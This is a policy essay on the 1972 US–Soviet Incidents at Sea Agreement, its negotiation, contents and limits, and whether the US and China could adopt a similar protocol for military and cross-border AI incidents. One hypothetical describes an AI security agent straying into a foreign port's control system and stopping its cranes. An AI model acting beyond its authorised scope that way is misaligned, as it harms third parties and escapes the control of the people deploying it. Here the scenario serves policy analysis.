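# The 1972 US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement as a template for AI incident protocols

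## What the 1972 agreement was and where it came from

The Agreement on the Prevention of Incidents On and Over the High Seas (INCSEA) is an accord between the United States and the Soviet Union on how their warships and military aircraft should behave when they meet outside territorial waters. John Warner, the US Secretary of the Navy, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the commander of the Soviet Navy, signed it in Moscow on 25 May 1972. It entered into force the same day, according to the State Department's *Prevention of incidents on and over high seas*. The agreement sets rules of conduct and signalling, gives each navy a direct way to complain to the other, and provides for yearly meetings of naval delegations, but it does not limit weapons. The U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021) reported that American and Russian officers were still meeting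 under it in May 2021, long after the Soviet Union dissolved. Researchers have proposed agreements modelled on INCSEA to keep military AI systems from setting off a crisis.

### Encounters before 1972

The violence began in the air during the 1950s, when American aircraft flew along the Soviet border, and sometimes across it, to locate radars. Soviet forces shot a number of them down, and in July 1953 American fighters shot down a Soviet passenger plane. More than a hundred airmen died in those years, according to *Incidents at Sea*, McKinney's (2019) review of a book by the naval historian David Winkler. The sea was quieter, because Soviet strategists believed that nuclear weapons had made navies irrelevant. They changed their minds after July 1960, when the American submarine *George Washington* fired a ballistic missile from under water. The Soviets first sent spy ships disguised as trawlers,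 which cut in close to American aircraft carriers to harass them and collect intelligence. These ships were unarmed, so a collision with one was unlikely to turn into a battle. That risk grew in the second half of the 1960s, when Soviet warships joined them.

William D. Smith's *Incidents-At-Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* says that by then the Soviet Navy had grown from a coastal force into one that sailed to the same trouble spots as the Americans. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) reports that the Soviets had twenty-five cruisers to the Americans' nine and the largest submarine fleet in the world, and that in 1970 they held an exercise with more than 200 ships. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Conflict and Cooperation* (1996) opens with Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, the head of the US Navy, telling senators in March 1971 that his service would lose a conventional war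 against the Soviet Navy. Zumwalt was speaking to the committee that decided his budget, and Pedrozo's judgement is milder. He writes that the Americans kept their lead in technology and carriers but now had a rival of comparable strength. The Vietnam War also brought the two navies into contact by drawing American ships into waters where Soviet ships operated.

The incidents took a few regular forms. Aircraft made low passes over ships. Ships and aircraft rehearsed attacks on each other with real weapons aimed at their targets. Ships also "shouldered" one another, steering against another vessel to push it off course. Shouldering was tactically useful because a carrier has to hold a steady course while it launches and recovers aircraft. A rival ship that crosses its bow can stop flight operations, so the carrier's escorts put themselves in the way.

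The best-documented case involved the American destroyer *Walker*, which was screening the carrier *Hornet* in the Sea of Japan in May 1967. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Shouldering Incident Reminiscent of Sea of Japan Bumpings* (2016) gives an almost minute-by-minute account. On the morning of 10 May, a Soviet destroyer came within a hundred yards of the *Walker* fourteen times in about two hours, twice within fifty feet, until the two hulls rubbed together for about a minute. The next afternoon the *Walker* collided with a second Soviet destroyer, and both ships were holed above the waterline. Nobody appeared to be hurt on either day. Within two minutes of the second collision, the Soviet ship signalled that the American captain had broken the international rules of the road. He concluded that the Soviets had written the message beforehand, and replied by citing Rule 21 of the same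 rules.

Soviet accounts of those two days largely blame the *Walker* instead. The captain of the first Soviet ship recalled that the *Walker* had run her side onto his, and Gorshkov told the newspaper *Izvestia* that the American destroyer had approached with her fenders already lowered, which he took as proof of intent. *The 1967 Walker–Besslednyi Collision* (Streifer and Sabitov, 2020) collects this testimony and also argues that the first Soviet ship was the *Veskii*, not the *Besslednyi* as American records state.

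Minor collisions became a matter for governments within hours. The American task group reported to the Joint Chiefs of Staff by priority message, and the State Department called in the senior Soviet diplomat in Washington. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, suggested giving American captains specific guidance for protecting their ships, including the use of their weapons. Gorshkov called this irresponsible and asked his readers to imagine warships opening fire on each other whenever they collided.

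Gorshkov was describing inadvertent escalation, in which an accident or a misread action starts a slide towards conflict that neither side intended. A mock attack and the first seconds of a real one look the same from the bridge of the target. The captain there has little time and may have a duty to act. US forces today must defend themselves against "demonstrated hostile intent", and Moss, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, asks at what point a high-speed pass at deck level meets that description. If the captain fires, the other side sees an unprovoked attack. Winkler (2022) writes in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* that the agreement's negotiators wanted to prevent a misstep by a single ship or aircraft commander, at a tense moment, that the other side could mistake for an act of war.

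### From the proposal to the signature

The United States proposed talks on "safety at sea" in the spring of 1968, through the State Department and the Soviet foreign ministry. An account on the website of the Federation of American Scientists dates the proposal to March, while Winkler's doctoral dissertation, *Cold War at sea*, has April. Winkler is the specialist, so April is the safer choice, though little depends on it. Either month puts the proposal before the deadliest American–Soviet accident of that year. On 25 May 1968 a Soviet Tu-16 bomber, after several close passes of the carrier *Essex*, crashed into the Norwegian Sea and killed everyone on board. (Pedrozo places the *Walker* collisions two weeks before that crash. They had happened a year earlier.)

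Moscow did not answer the proposal for two and a half years, although it had grievances of its own. The Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* records the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, complaining to the American ambassador that a US destroyer had collided with a Soviet merchant ship and that Washington had blamed the merchant ship instead of apologising. On 9 November 1970, a Soviet destroyer cut across the bow of the British carrier *Ark Royal* in the eastern Mediterranean to disrupt her flying. The carrier struck the destroyer and threw seven Soviet sailors into the water, two of whom died. The next day, according to the Naval Historical Foundation, the Soviet government accepted talks with the Americans. One day is very short for such a decision, so the collision probably hastened a reply that was already in preparation.

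Washington then had to work out its negotiating position. The National Security Council's *National Security Study Memorandum 119* (1971), dated 19 February, gave the State Department, the Pentagon and the CIA until 8 March to set out the issues, the likely Soviet positions and a negotiating plan. It required them to weigh military and intelligence factors against relations with Moscow, international law and maritime practice, and to consider allies' interests.

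The first round took place in Moscow in October 1971, with Warner, then Under Secretary of the Navy, leading the American side. The Federation of American Scientists dates it to 1 October, which is almost certainly a slip for 11 October. Moss puts the round in the same week as the announcement that President Nixon would visit Moscow, and the State Department's documentary volume *Soviet Union, October 1971–May 1972* opens with the White House briefing on that announcement, held on Tuesday 12 October.

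The two chairmen came out of the Moscow round with a provisional text that still needed their governments' approval. The following month, Sonnenfeldt (1971), in *NSSM on US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Talks*, forwarded Warner's report to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, along with a draft memorandum for the president. The provisional text contained all the major American objectives, partly because the Soviets had agreed to put off discussing encounters between aircraft, which Warner's instructions did not allow him to discuss. They would expect something in return at a second round, and Warner thought they would withhold final approval until they got it. Sonnenfeldt favoured continuing the talks, provided that the American position protected "our operational and intelligence interests".

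A week later Kissinger (1971), in *National Security Study Memorandum 140*, ordered the study that Warner had asked for, due by 8 December. Two of its questions shaped the final agreement. One was what the Soviets would want to say about American military aircraft flying near their aircraft and ships. The other was whether an agreement should be an understanding between the two navies or something between the two governments. INCSEA is formally an agreement between governments, but the heads of the two navies signed it and naval officers have run it. Unlike a treaty in the American constitutional sense, it did not need the Senate's consent.

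The second round took place in Washington in May 1972. Several accounts date it to 17 May, which is more likely the day it closed than the day it opened. Smith says each round lasted nine days, so a round that opened on the 17th would have ended in Washington on the day of the signing in Moscow.

Both sides made concessions. The Soviets wanted the text to set fixed minimum distances that ships and aircraft must keep from each other, but the Americans insisted on general standards of conduct. According to Moss, an agreement became possible only when the Soviets accepted general standards, on the promise that the two sides could return to the question of distances. The final text also covers aircraft approaching other aircraft, which Warner could not offer the Soviets in October. The sequence of the White House papers suggests that the Americans conceded this in exchange.

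Smith attributes the speed of the talks to naval staffs having a practical discussion away from political attention. This is partly right, but it leaves out the months of work between government departments before each round and the summit, which set a deadline and, in McKinney's reading, gave the talks urgency and legitimacy. Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had nearly a dozen agreements ready to sign the week of the summit, and the press and the public focused on those about nuclear weapons.

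### What the agreement contains

The agreement has five working parts. First, it covers the ships and aircraft of both sides' armed forces on and over the high seas, though Smith notes that, at American insistence, it has no rules for submarines operating against submarines. Second, it sets rules of conduct, which Pedrozo's summary places in Articles II to IV. Ships must obey the international rules for preventing collisions, stay well clear of each other and keep out of the other side's formations, and they may not simulate attacks or shine lights on each other's bridges. Pilots must approach with caution and may not perform aerobatics over ships. Third, ships in sight of one another use agreed international signals, and under Article VI each side announces dangerous activities in advance, usually by three to five days. Fourth, the navies pass information about incidents through their naval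 attachés, the naval officers posted to each other's capitals. Fifth, the two countries take turns hosting an annual review. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler 2016) recounts that the first review opened in Washington on 14 May 1973 and led within days to a protocol that protects non-military ships from mock attacks.

Much of the conduct section rests on the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs), which neither navy invented. They specify which vessel gives way, which lights and shapes a ship must show, and which sound and light signals it must make. They apply to warships as well as merchant ships. The U.S. Code, for example, requires "all vessels, public and private" under American jurisdiction to follow them on the high seas.

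Collision rules already existed before INCSEA, and American and Soviet captains in the Sea of Japan were quoting them at each other in 1967. The present COLREGs came later. Governments adopted them on 20 October 1972, five months after INCSEA was signed in Moscow, and they took effect only in July 1977. Pedrozo infers that in 1972 the two navies had no duty to follow the COLREGs in their encounters, and that INCSEA filled the gap, but this is true only of the new text. The older rules were written for merchant ships that want to avoid each other, and barely covered a destroyer that comes close on purpose or where it may point its guns. INCSEA repeated the general code and added the prohibitions that only rival navies need.

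### Why it left the fleets alone

Diplomats class INCSEA as a confidence-building measure, a step by which rivals reduce secrecy and misunderstanding without limiting the size or power of their forces. The same Moscow summit also produced arms control agreements, which do set such limits. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted defences against missiles, and an interim agreement limited strategic nuclear arms. Under INCSEA, a destroyer can keep all its torpedoes, but its captain must not aim the tubes at the other side's ships in peacetime. The Federation of American Scientists says the agreement has no direct effect on the "size, weaponry, or force structure" of either party. It is meant to prevent wars caused by accident, miscalculation or a failure of communication.

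This limited scope made the agreement easier to reach. Arms control needs counting rules and a way to check the count, and each side has to consider whether the final numbers leave it weaker. Rules on how close ships may steer avoid these problems, and each navy can see from its own ships whether the other is complying. INCSEA also did not require either side to stop watching the other, which Washington in particular would not have accepted. The text assumes surveillance will continue and requires a ship that shadows another to keep a safe distance and avoid "embarrassing or endangering the ships under surveillance", as quoted in *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex* (Raynova, 2016).

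The drawback of a confidence-building measure is that it leaves the rivalry unchanged. After 1972, the Soviet fleet could keep growing, and both navies could keep sending ships to the same crises. INCSEA made it less likely that those ships would start a fight by mistake, but it could not stop a government that wanted one.

### Two kinds of AI event

Proposals to carry this model over to artificial intelligence have two quite different situations in view.

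A military AI encounter is a meeting between rival forces in which an AI-enabled system on at least one side affects what happens. Suppose a frigate is shadowing a rival's uncrewed patrol boat, whose software chooses its course. The frigate turns slightly, the software classes the turn as a threat, and the boat swings across the frigate's bow. The frigate's captain has seconds to decide whether somebody ordered the maneuver. An encounter with a fully crewed destroyer also counts if the destroyer's software wrongly labels an approaching aircraft as hostile and the crew believes the label.

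A cross-border AI incident is an event, outside a military encounter, in which an AI system causes, or nearly causes, harm that another state may notice or suffer. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to look for security holes in its own network. The agent follows a connection into the control system of a port in a neighbouring country, and the cranes there stop for an afternoon. The port authority sees an intrusion from abroad and cannot tell whether it is an error or an attack.

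Either event could lead to inadvertent escalation, because in both a government must guess intent from a machine's behaviour. But only the encounter between the frigate and the patrol boat is much like those in the Sea of Japan in 1967, with two armed forces in sight of each other and a navy responsible for each vessel. At the port there is no commander to signal to, the company may not know what its agent has done, and its government may first hear of it from the other side.

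## Judging whether two rivals are ready for such an agreement

Rules of conduct help only when both sides want fewer accidents. A government that benefits from dangerous encounters can sign the rules and carry on as before, so anyone drafting an agreement like INCSEA should first find out what each rival wants. *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* (Redden and Saunders, 2012) identifies why Moscow and Washington had come to want an agreement by 1972, then examines whether Washington and Beijing had the same motives.

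### Why both navies wanted an agreement

Redden and Saunders name three main motives for the agreement: fear that an incident would escalate, surveillance that left both sides equally open to harassment, and détente, the easing of political relations in the early 1970s. They think the fear of escalation probably mattered most, though the evidence is not enough to weigh the three exactly.

That fear grew as incidents moved from the air to the sea. An air incident usually involved a few aircraft in a known place, and ground controllers directed the pilots throughout, so commanders had some time to think. Ships met in larger numbers and could meet anywhere. The Soviet exercise of 1970 showed that large forces from both fleets could end up close together, where a clash between two ships might draw in others before either capital could stop it. The two governments, whose nuclear arsenals were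 growing fast, were also rivals worldwide, so a clash in one ocean could bring a response in another.

A Soviet interpreter at the talks said privately that the Soviet navy's leaders also doubted the maturity and ship-handling of some of their own young officers, and that this was why Moscow had accepted the American offer. The remark comes from one person, but it fits the timing, since more Soviet ships were then sailing far from home.

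For most of the early Cold War, the United States could watch the Soviet Union from bases across Europe and Asia, and the Soviets had little to match them. A rule protecting surveillance craft would have protected mainly American ones. From the late 1950s the Soviets acquired more intelligence ships and long-range Tu-95 aircraft, which they sent to both American coasts and used to follow American fleets around the world. By 1970 each navy was collecting valuable information with craft that the other could harass, so a rule protecting those craft was useful to both.

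Détente mattered less because relations had improved only modestly. The two governments had signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and agreed to start talks on limiting nuclear arms, and a naval agreement could build on that cooperation.

Redden and Saunders, citing Winkler, give two smaller Soviet motives for the agreement. The Soviet merchant fleet had grown too large for the navy to protect, and agreed rules might shield it from American warships. The agreement also brought the Soviet Navy prestige, because no other branch of the Soviet forces had a formal relationship with its American counterpart. The navy could use this when it competed with the other branches for money.

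Most of these motives are selfish, so a drafter can look for them without asking whether the rivals trust each other.

### What the allied agreements suggest

Moscow later signed similar agreements with eleven other NATO members. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* counts twelve because it includes the United States. Britain signed in 1986, West Germany in 1988, France, Italy and Norway in 1989, Spain and the Netherlands in 1990, and Canada in 1991. Greece and Portugal also have agreements. Russia signed one with Turkey in 2004, which took effect in 2008.

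These dates suggest that politics affected the timing more than Redden and Saunders allow. After the *Ark Royal* collision of 1970, Britain had as much reason as any country to want rules, but it signed its agreement sixteen years later, when relations with Moscow were starting to improve. Most of the others followed as the Cold War ended. Equal exposure explains little here, because Portugal had no surveillance fleet comparable to the Soviet one. The later signatories could also copy a text that had worked for more than a decade, so they probably needed less reason to sign than the first pair did.

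### Rules on paper: the United States and China

Dangerous encounters between the United States and China continued even though the two countries had rules and meetings. The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA), signed in January 1998, provides for regular talks between the two militaries but has no detailed rules of conduct. Redden and Saunders report that the Americans wanted to use the talks to work out procedures for ships and aircraft, while the Chinese wanted to discuss broader political and military questions. Pedrozo, who worked in the Pentagon while the MMCA was being negotiated, complains that Chinese delegates used the meetings to protest American arms sales to Taiwan.

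The rules came from COLREGs, which applied to both navies, and the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES), a voluntary set of safety procedures and signals. Pacific navies had an early version of CUES by 2003, and 21 of them, including the American and Chinese navies, adopted the current version in 2014. The early version left it to the states involved to settle any dispute.

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane about seventy miles off the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died. The EP-3 made an emergency landing at a military airfield on the island, where China held its crew for eleven days. Redden and Saunders write that the two militaries then suspended contacts for more than a year. The break cannot have been complete, because Pedrozo records meetings about the collision under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement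 (MMCA) in Guam that September and in Beijing that December.

The best-known incident at sea took place south of Hainan on 8 March 2009, when the American surveillance ship *Impeccable* was towing a cable of underwater listening equipment. Three Chinese government vessels directed two cargo ships, which tried to snag the cable. When that failed, the cargo ships stopped in front of the *Impeccable*, forcing it to make an emergency stop. Two months later, Chinese fishing vessels came within ninety feet of another surveillance ship, the *Victorious*, whose crew drove them off with a water hose.

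All three incidents took place in China's exclusive economic zone, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from a coast where the coastal state controls fishing and other resources. The United States holds that foreign forces may collect intelligence there, but China regards this as a hostile act and wants it to stop.

Redden and Saunders conclude that China was using danger as a tool, making what the American strategist Thomas Schelling called a "threat that leaves something to chance". China created a situation in which an accident might happen that neither side could fully control, and left the Americans to decide whether the *Impeccable*'s mission was worth the risk. It did not threaten to sink the ship, which would have meant war. The side that fears an accident more should give way first, and Chinese officers believed that side was the United States. One of them told American counterparts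 in 2011 that China cared about the safety of its people but cared more about national security. If Redden and Saunders are right, better rules would not have helped, because any rule that made the encounters safer would have weakened the tactic.

The argument rests on conduct and conversation rather than records of Chinese decisions, and Redden and Saunders admit that Beijing may have had no single view. But the locations of the dangerous incidents support their argument, since they clustered where China wanted the Americans gone. Elsewhere, the Chinese navy worked professionally with the Americans against pirates in the Gulf of Aden. Its pilots also intercepted many American aircraft without trouble, so the crews evidently knew how to behave safely.

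Redden and Saunders compare the two rivalries on six points:

| Condition | Soviet Union, about 1971 | China, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of escalation | High, with heavy past losses and incidents around the world | Low, with few losses and incidents mostly near China |
| Surveillance | Each side watched the other's coasts and fleets | Mostly American, near China |
| Political relations | Hostile but improving | More cooperative, but competition was growing faster |
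| Naval balance | Close to parity | Roughly that of the early 1960s |
| Gain for the rival's navy at home | Prestige from dealing with the US Navy | Prestige from standing up to it |
| Merchant shipping | Open to American harassment | Far more important, but the US Navy left it alone |

The two countries also disagreed about whether navies could solve practical problems while political disputes went on. American officers expected that they could, based on their Cold War experience, but Chinese officials said that good political relations had to come first.

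### Pedrozo's case against a US–China INCSEA

Some officers recommended an agreement anyway. Admiral Timothy Keating did so in 2007, before he took over the US Pacific Command, and two retired admirals, the American Eric McVadon and the Australian Sam Bateman, did so after the *Impeccable* incident. Pedrozo accepts that an agreement could in theory reduce miscalculation, but he gives six reasons against it.

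Two of his objections concern status. The first is that China's navy was not a global force in 2012 (by his count, the United States had eleven aircraft carriers and China had none), so an agreement would overstate its importance and might win it a larger share of the defence budget. Redden and Saunders expect the opposite effect on the budget, because the Chinese navy earned public support and money by confronting American ships and could lose both by making peace with them. Neither side has evidence from inside the Chinese budget process. His second objection is that an agreement would cast the relationship as a new Cold War. But Spain and the Netherlands signed their agreements with Moscow in 1990, when hostility was fading, which suggests an agreement need not imply a Cold War.

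Pedrozo also argues that existing rules are sufficient and that China breaks its promises. He lists Chinese actions against Vietnamese, Philippine and Japanese vessels, and expects China to ignore a new agreement too. Redden and Saunders, writing two months later, agree that the maritime rules were adequate but propose a different remedy, because they think China's behaviour rests on a calculation that Washington could change. For example, the United States could tolerate some Chinese intelligence collection in return for Chinese tolerance of its own, or react to an incident more strongly than Beijing expects. They concede that the harsher options would involve the United States violating the norms it wants China to accept.

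Pedrozo's legal objection is more serious. Washington and Moscow both wanted warships to move freely, so they could settle even a serious dispute. After Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in 1988, they took eighteen months to agree on a common reading of the law. China did not share that interest in free movement. Pedrozo predicted that Beijing would use negotiations to demand minimum distances, as the Soviets had, and then try to end American surveillance altogether.

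Later events count against this prediction. The two militaries now hold yearly reviews of their memorandum on rules of behaviour for air and sea encounters, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026). American surveillance has still continued. Global Times' *US military maintaining high-intensity South China Sea operations raises risks* (2026) reported that a Chinese research group counted about 1,200 flights by large reconnaissance aircraft over the South China Sea in 2025.

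The objection that has held up best is that an agreement between navies does not cover the civilian vessels that do much of the harassing. Pedrozo found that civilian agencies were behind most of the harassment between 2005 and 2009, with cargo ships and trawlers joining in at the end. The shift away from the navy seems to have continued. *Why PLA jet sorties near Taiwan dropped to a 3-year low* (Zhang, 2026) describes Beijing halving its military flights near Taiwan in the first half of 2026 while sending out more coastguard patrols. A drafter could answer this objection by covering more kinds of vessel, provided that the rival agrees to be responsible for them.

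### The forecast of 2012, checked in 2026

Redden and Saunders thought the missing motives might appear within 10 to 15 years, between 2022 and 2027. They reasoned that a larger Chinese navy would sail further, watch other countries' forces more closely and so acquire surveillance craft of its own to protect, though they did not regard this as guaranteed.

China's navy did grow, and the Pentagon's annual report called the country's military buildup "historic" (Noury, 2025, *China's military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says*). Meetings also became regular again. The two militaries had resumed talks on unsafe encounters by April 2024 (Baldor, 2024, *US-Chinese military talks resume on safety in the air and at sea*). They reviewed the encounter rules in 2025, then met under the MMCA in Hawaii in May 2026 and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. Global Times' *China, US hold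 military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) adds that a separate working group on crisis communication held its fourth meeting in Washington at the start of November. During the Shanghai session, President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed to draw up a plan for "strategic stability". Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in presenting the talks favourably, but the meetings did take place, and they look more like détente than anything Redden and Saunders saw in 2012.

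Conduct at sea has changed less. In October 2026, China sent naval forces to monitor an American warship near Sabina Shoal in the South China Sea and accused it of entering the area illegally (The Jerusalem Post, *China confronts US warship near Sabina Shoal as Taiwan tensions escalate*). The same month, the Philippines, an American ally, said a Chinese fighter had repeatedly flown close to one of its patrol aircraft, while China claimed the patrol aircraft had no right to be there (CNA, *China, Philippines trade accusations over South China Sea aircraft encounter*, 2026). In August, the head of the US Pacific Command had complained of coercion by China and others (ABC News, *Top US admiral warns against coercion, says no nation will dominate Indo-Pacific*, 2026).

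Beijing still objects more to the Americans' presence than to their seamanship. In 2023 its defence minister asked why foreign ships and jets came so close to China at all, and told their governments to mind their own business (Yeo, 2023, *China's defense minister defends country's response to 'provocation'*). A government that thinks this way has little reason to want rules that make the visits safer. Of the three main motives, then, détente has advanced the most and equal exposure the least.

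Fear of escalation is harder to judge, though there are certainly grounds for it. Swaine (2026), in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, describes a crisis simulation in which the American team believed it was signalling restraint but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. Real movements are also easy to misread. Chinese military activity in the Western Pacific rose sharply in October and November 2026, which Yang (2026), in *What China's Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn't*, attributes to several operations that happened to overlap rather than one coordinated exercise. But Redden and Saunders had found that Chinese leaders considered such risks manageable, and a simulation cannot show that those leaders have changed their minds.

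### Do both governments fear the same AI accidents?

The clearest overlap between the United States and China is over nuclear weapons. Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) treats the dialogue and the AI incident channel that the two governments agreed on in September 2026 as confidence-building measures. Lonergan finds that both governments want the military advantages of AI but fear what it might do to decisions about using nuclear weapons. A 2021 Chinese position paper warned that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts. In 2024, President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Reaching that agreement took a year of hard diplomacy, according to CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026).

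Chinese and American experts share some wider fears about AI. In Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, a contributor from a Beijing research centre describes unofficial talks, covering loss of control over AI systems, cyberattacks and biological threats, at which specialists from both countries voiced similar concerns. By September 2026, fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the two leaders' agenda, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

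Lonergan notes that China also judges AI by its effect on the security of the regime and the party. Washington does not share this concern in the same form. One danger listed in a commentary on the website China-US Focus is that one country could generate false audio, video and news to disrupt the other's public opinion. If the two governments negotiated a definition of an "AI incident", the Chinese side might want to include such material, and the American side might see that as an attempt to control speech.

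Both governments also fear falling behind, and an incident agreement would not address that fear, just as INCSEA did not limit the size of the fleets. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) cites the idea that a rival's progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could prompt a preventive strike, and presents it as an example of the hype around military AI. A government that took this idea seriously would worry more about its rival succeeding with AI than about its rival having an accident.

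The American and Soviet navies negotiated after years of collisions, whereas fears about military AI rest much more on forecasts. Sisson, an American analyst writing for Brookings, distinguishes measures that make an AI-powered military crisis less likely from measures that limit the harm if one occurs. Sisson finds no accepted way to estimate how likely any type of crisis is. Xiao takes up this point from the Chinese side in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. Without such estimates, the two governments may agree that AI is dangerous but disagree about which accident to prevent first.

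### Are they equally exposed?

Rivals are largely ready for an agreement on AI incidents involving nuclear weapons. If software misreads a radar signal and officers believe it, both countries are in danger, no matter which one wrote the software. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that cooperation on AI may have more potential in the nuclear field than elsewhere, and this shared danger is a good reason to think so.

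Encounters with uncrewed craft are different because they have the same geography as the older dispute. The Chinese expert quoted in the Global Times report on American activity said the growing use of unmanned platforms was a source of instability. In 2012 China flew no intelligence patrols against Hawaii or the American mainland. As long as most surveillance happens near China, most of the uncrewed craft exposed to harassment will be American, and China will have the same reason as before to make their work risky. It may also have fewer reasons to hold back, since ramming a drone kills nobody. But the tactic would put less pressure on Washington, which would have no crew to worry about. Collisions are therefore likely to become more frequent, though each would be less likely to start a war.

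Exposure is also uneven for AI systems outside the armed forces. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group sceptical of arms control, argues that China is behind in foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that other AI products depend on. If so, a duty to report accidents with the most advanced models would fall mainly on the United States, and China would learn more than it disclosed. The institute also expects China to cheat on any AI agreement while American companies obey it. Its objection is to limits on the technology, which an incident agreement would not set, so China would gain less by cheating on one. But cheating would be easier to hide than at sea, where the other ship's crew can see a destroyer come within fifty feet, because a software failure inside a company may have no foreign witnesses.

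### Détente and the smaller motives

Political relations now favour an AI agreement more than they favoured a naval one in 2012, but they differ from those of 1972, when the United States and the Soviet Union signed INCSEA alongside limits on nuclear arms. Perry World House describes the reverse trend in 2026, when the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces expired in February without a successor. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) write in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* that neither the United States nor China is ready to slow down, but that they have plenty to discuss. Their competition over AI need not prevent an incident agreement, just as naval rivalry did not prevent INCSEA.

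China's preference for settling political questions first may now help. Xi and Trump have given their approval, and Chinese officers describe the MMCA talks as carrying out what the two leaders agreed. But that approval can disappear if the leaders fall out.

Prestige also works differently in the AI case. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the proposed AI dialogue as one between the "No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers", which gives China a recognised rank much as INCSEA did for the Soviet Navy. In 1972, however, the prestige went to the service that would run the agreement, so Soviet admirals had a personal interest in preserving it. Bessent prepared the AI dialogue with a Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng. A drafter would want to know which officials in each country will gain from making the agreement work, and whether they command the people and systems that cause the incidents.

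## Deciding which incidents the agreement covers

An agreement with too narrow a scope may not cover the next dangerous encounter, while one with too broad a scope brings in legal disputes that naval officers cannot settle, or more reports than anyone can read. The American and Soviet navies began with a narrow scope, which their governments gradually widened. Choosing an initial scope is harder for AI because there is no agreed definition of an "AI incident".

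### The limits of the naval agreement

INCSEA does not define an incident. *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* (Raynova, 2016) reproduces the reporting clause, under which the navies exchange "appropriate information" about collisions, incidents that cause damage, and "other incidents at sea" between their ships and aircraft. The open-ended last phrase is useful because it lets a navy complain when a destroyer aims its guns at one of its ships, even if nothing is damaged. The agreement instead limits its coverage by where an event happens and which craft take part.

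The agreement first applied on and over the "high seas", and the Naval War College's *Annotated Supplement to the Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* (1997) still used that term in the agreement's title. By 2021 the U.S. Navy was calling it the agreement on incidents over "Waters Outside the Limits of the Territorial Sea". The new wording probably came from a 1998 exchange of diplomatic notes, which U.S. Navy (2021) lists among the amendments. It clearly covers exclusive economic zones, which a government could argue are not "high seas". The difference would matter in any agreement with China, since the EP-3, *Impeccable* and *Victorious* incidents all took place in China's exclusive economic zone.

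The two governments extended the agreement to merchant and fishing vessels in a Protocol signed in Washington on 22 May 1973. The Federation of American Scientists traces the Protocol to the first meeting of a committee that INCSEA had created, where both sides concluded that the agreement would work better if it also covered non-military vessels. The Protocol forbids warships and military aircraft to aim weapons at the other side's non-military ships, or to launch or drop objects near them in a way that endangers them or other shipping.

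This protects civilian ships but places no obligations on them. A trawler that cuts across a carrier's bow may break the ordinary collision rules without breaking INCSEA. The gap mattered little while warships were the main offenders. It would matter far more in an agreement with China, whose civilian vessels, as Pedrozo objected, do much of the harassing.

INCSEA barely covers submarines. A surface ship exercising with a submerged submarine must show signals that warn other vessels of it. But a submarine patrolling alone does not have to signal, and the main provisions listed by the Naval War College include none for submarines operating against each other. The likely reason is that a submarine is useful only while it stays hidden, and a captain cannot keep clear of a boat whose position he does not know. As a result, the encounters in which captains could see least had no agreed rules.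 Governments will probably want the same exemption for their most secret AI systems.

The 1972 text also doesn't cover some newer equipment, such as lasers, which can blind a pilot or damage a ship's sensors. Most of the later agreements between Moscow and NATO members have a clause on lasers. Washington and Moscow dealt with them in a separate Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities, signed in June 1989, rather than amending INCSEA. It lists four kinds of event: unintended entry into the other country's territory, harmful use of lasers, hampering the other side's forces in areas that both have marked for special caution, and interference with command and control networks.

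The clause on networks is the closest precedent here for a software accident. A side that detects harmful interference with its military networks may tell the other. If the other side finds that its own activities are causing the interference, it must stop them quickly. The complaining side does not have to prove that the interference was deliberate or wait until it has done damage.

### The Black Sea in 1988: the right conduct, the wrong waters

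On 12 February 1988, the American cruiser *Yorktown* and destroyer *Caron* sailed seven to eleven miles off the Crimean coast, in waters the Soviet Union claimed as territorial. The crew of a Soviet frigate radioed the *Yorktown* to leave or be struck, and about seven minutes later steered into her. A second frigate hit the *Caron*. In a message reprinted in Aceves's *Diplomacy at Sea*, the *Yorktown*'s crew reported minor hull damage and two missiles left unusable. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that Pentagon officials could not recall a similar case of deliberate bumping during operations in the Black Sea. When the same two ships made a similar voyage in March 1986, the Soviet government only protested.

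This repeated the shouldering of the 1960s, and it would have violated INCSEA on the high seas. But Washington argued that its ships were in innocent passage, the right of a foreign ship to cross a country's territorial sea if it does nothing to threaten that country. That right matters only inside a territorial sea, where INCSEA does not apply, so the American argument put the incident outside the agreement.

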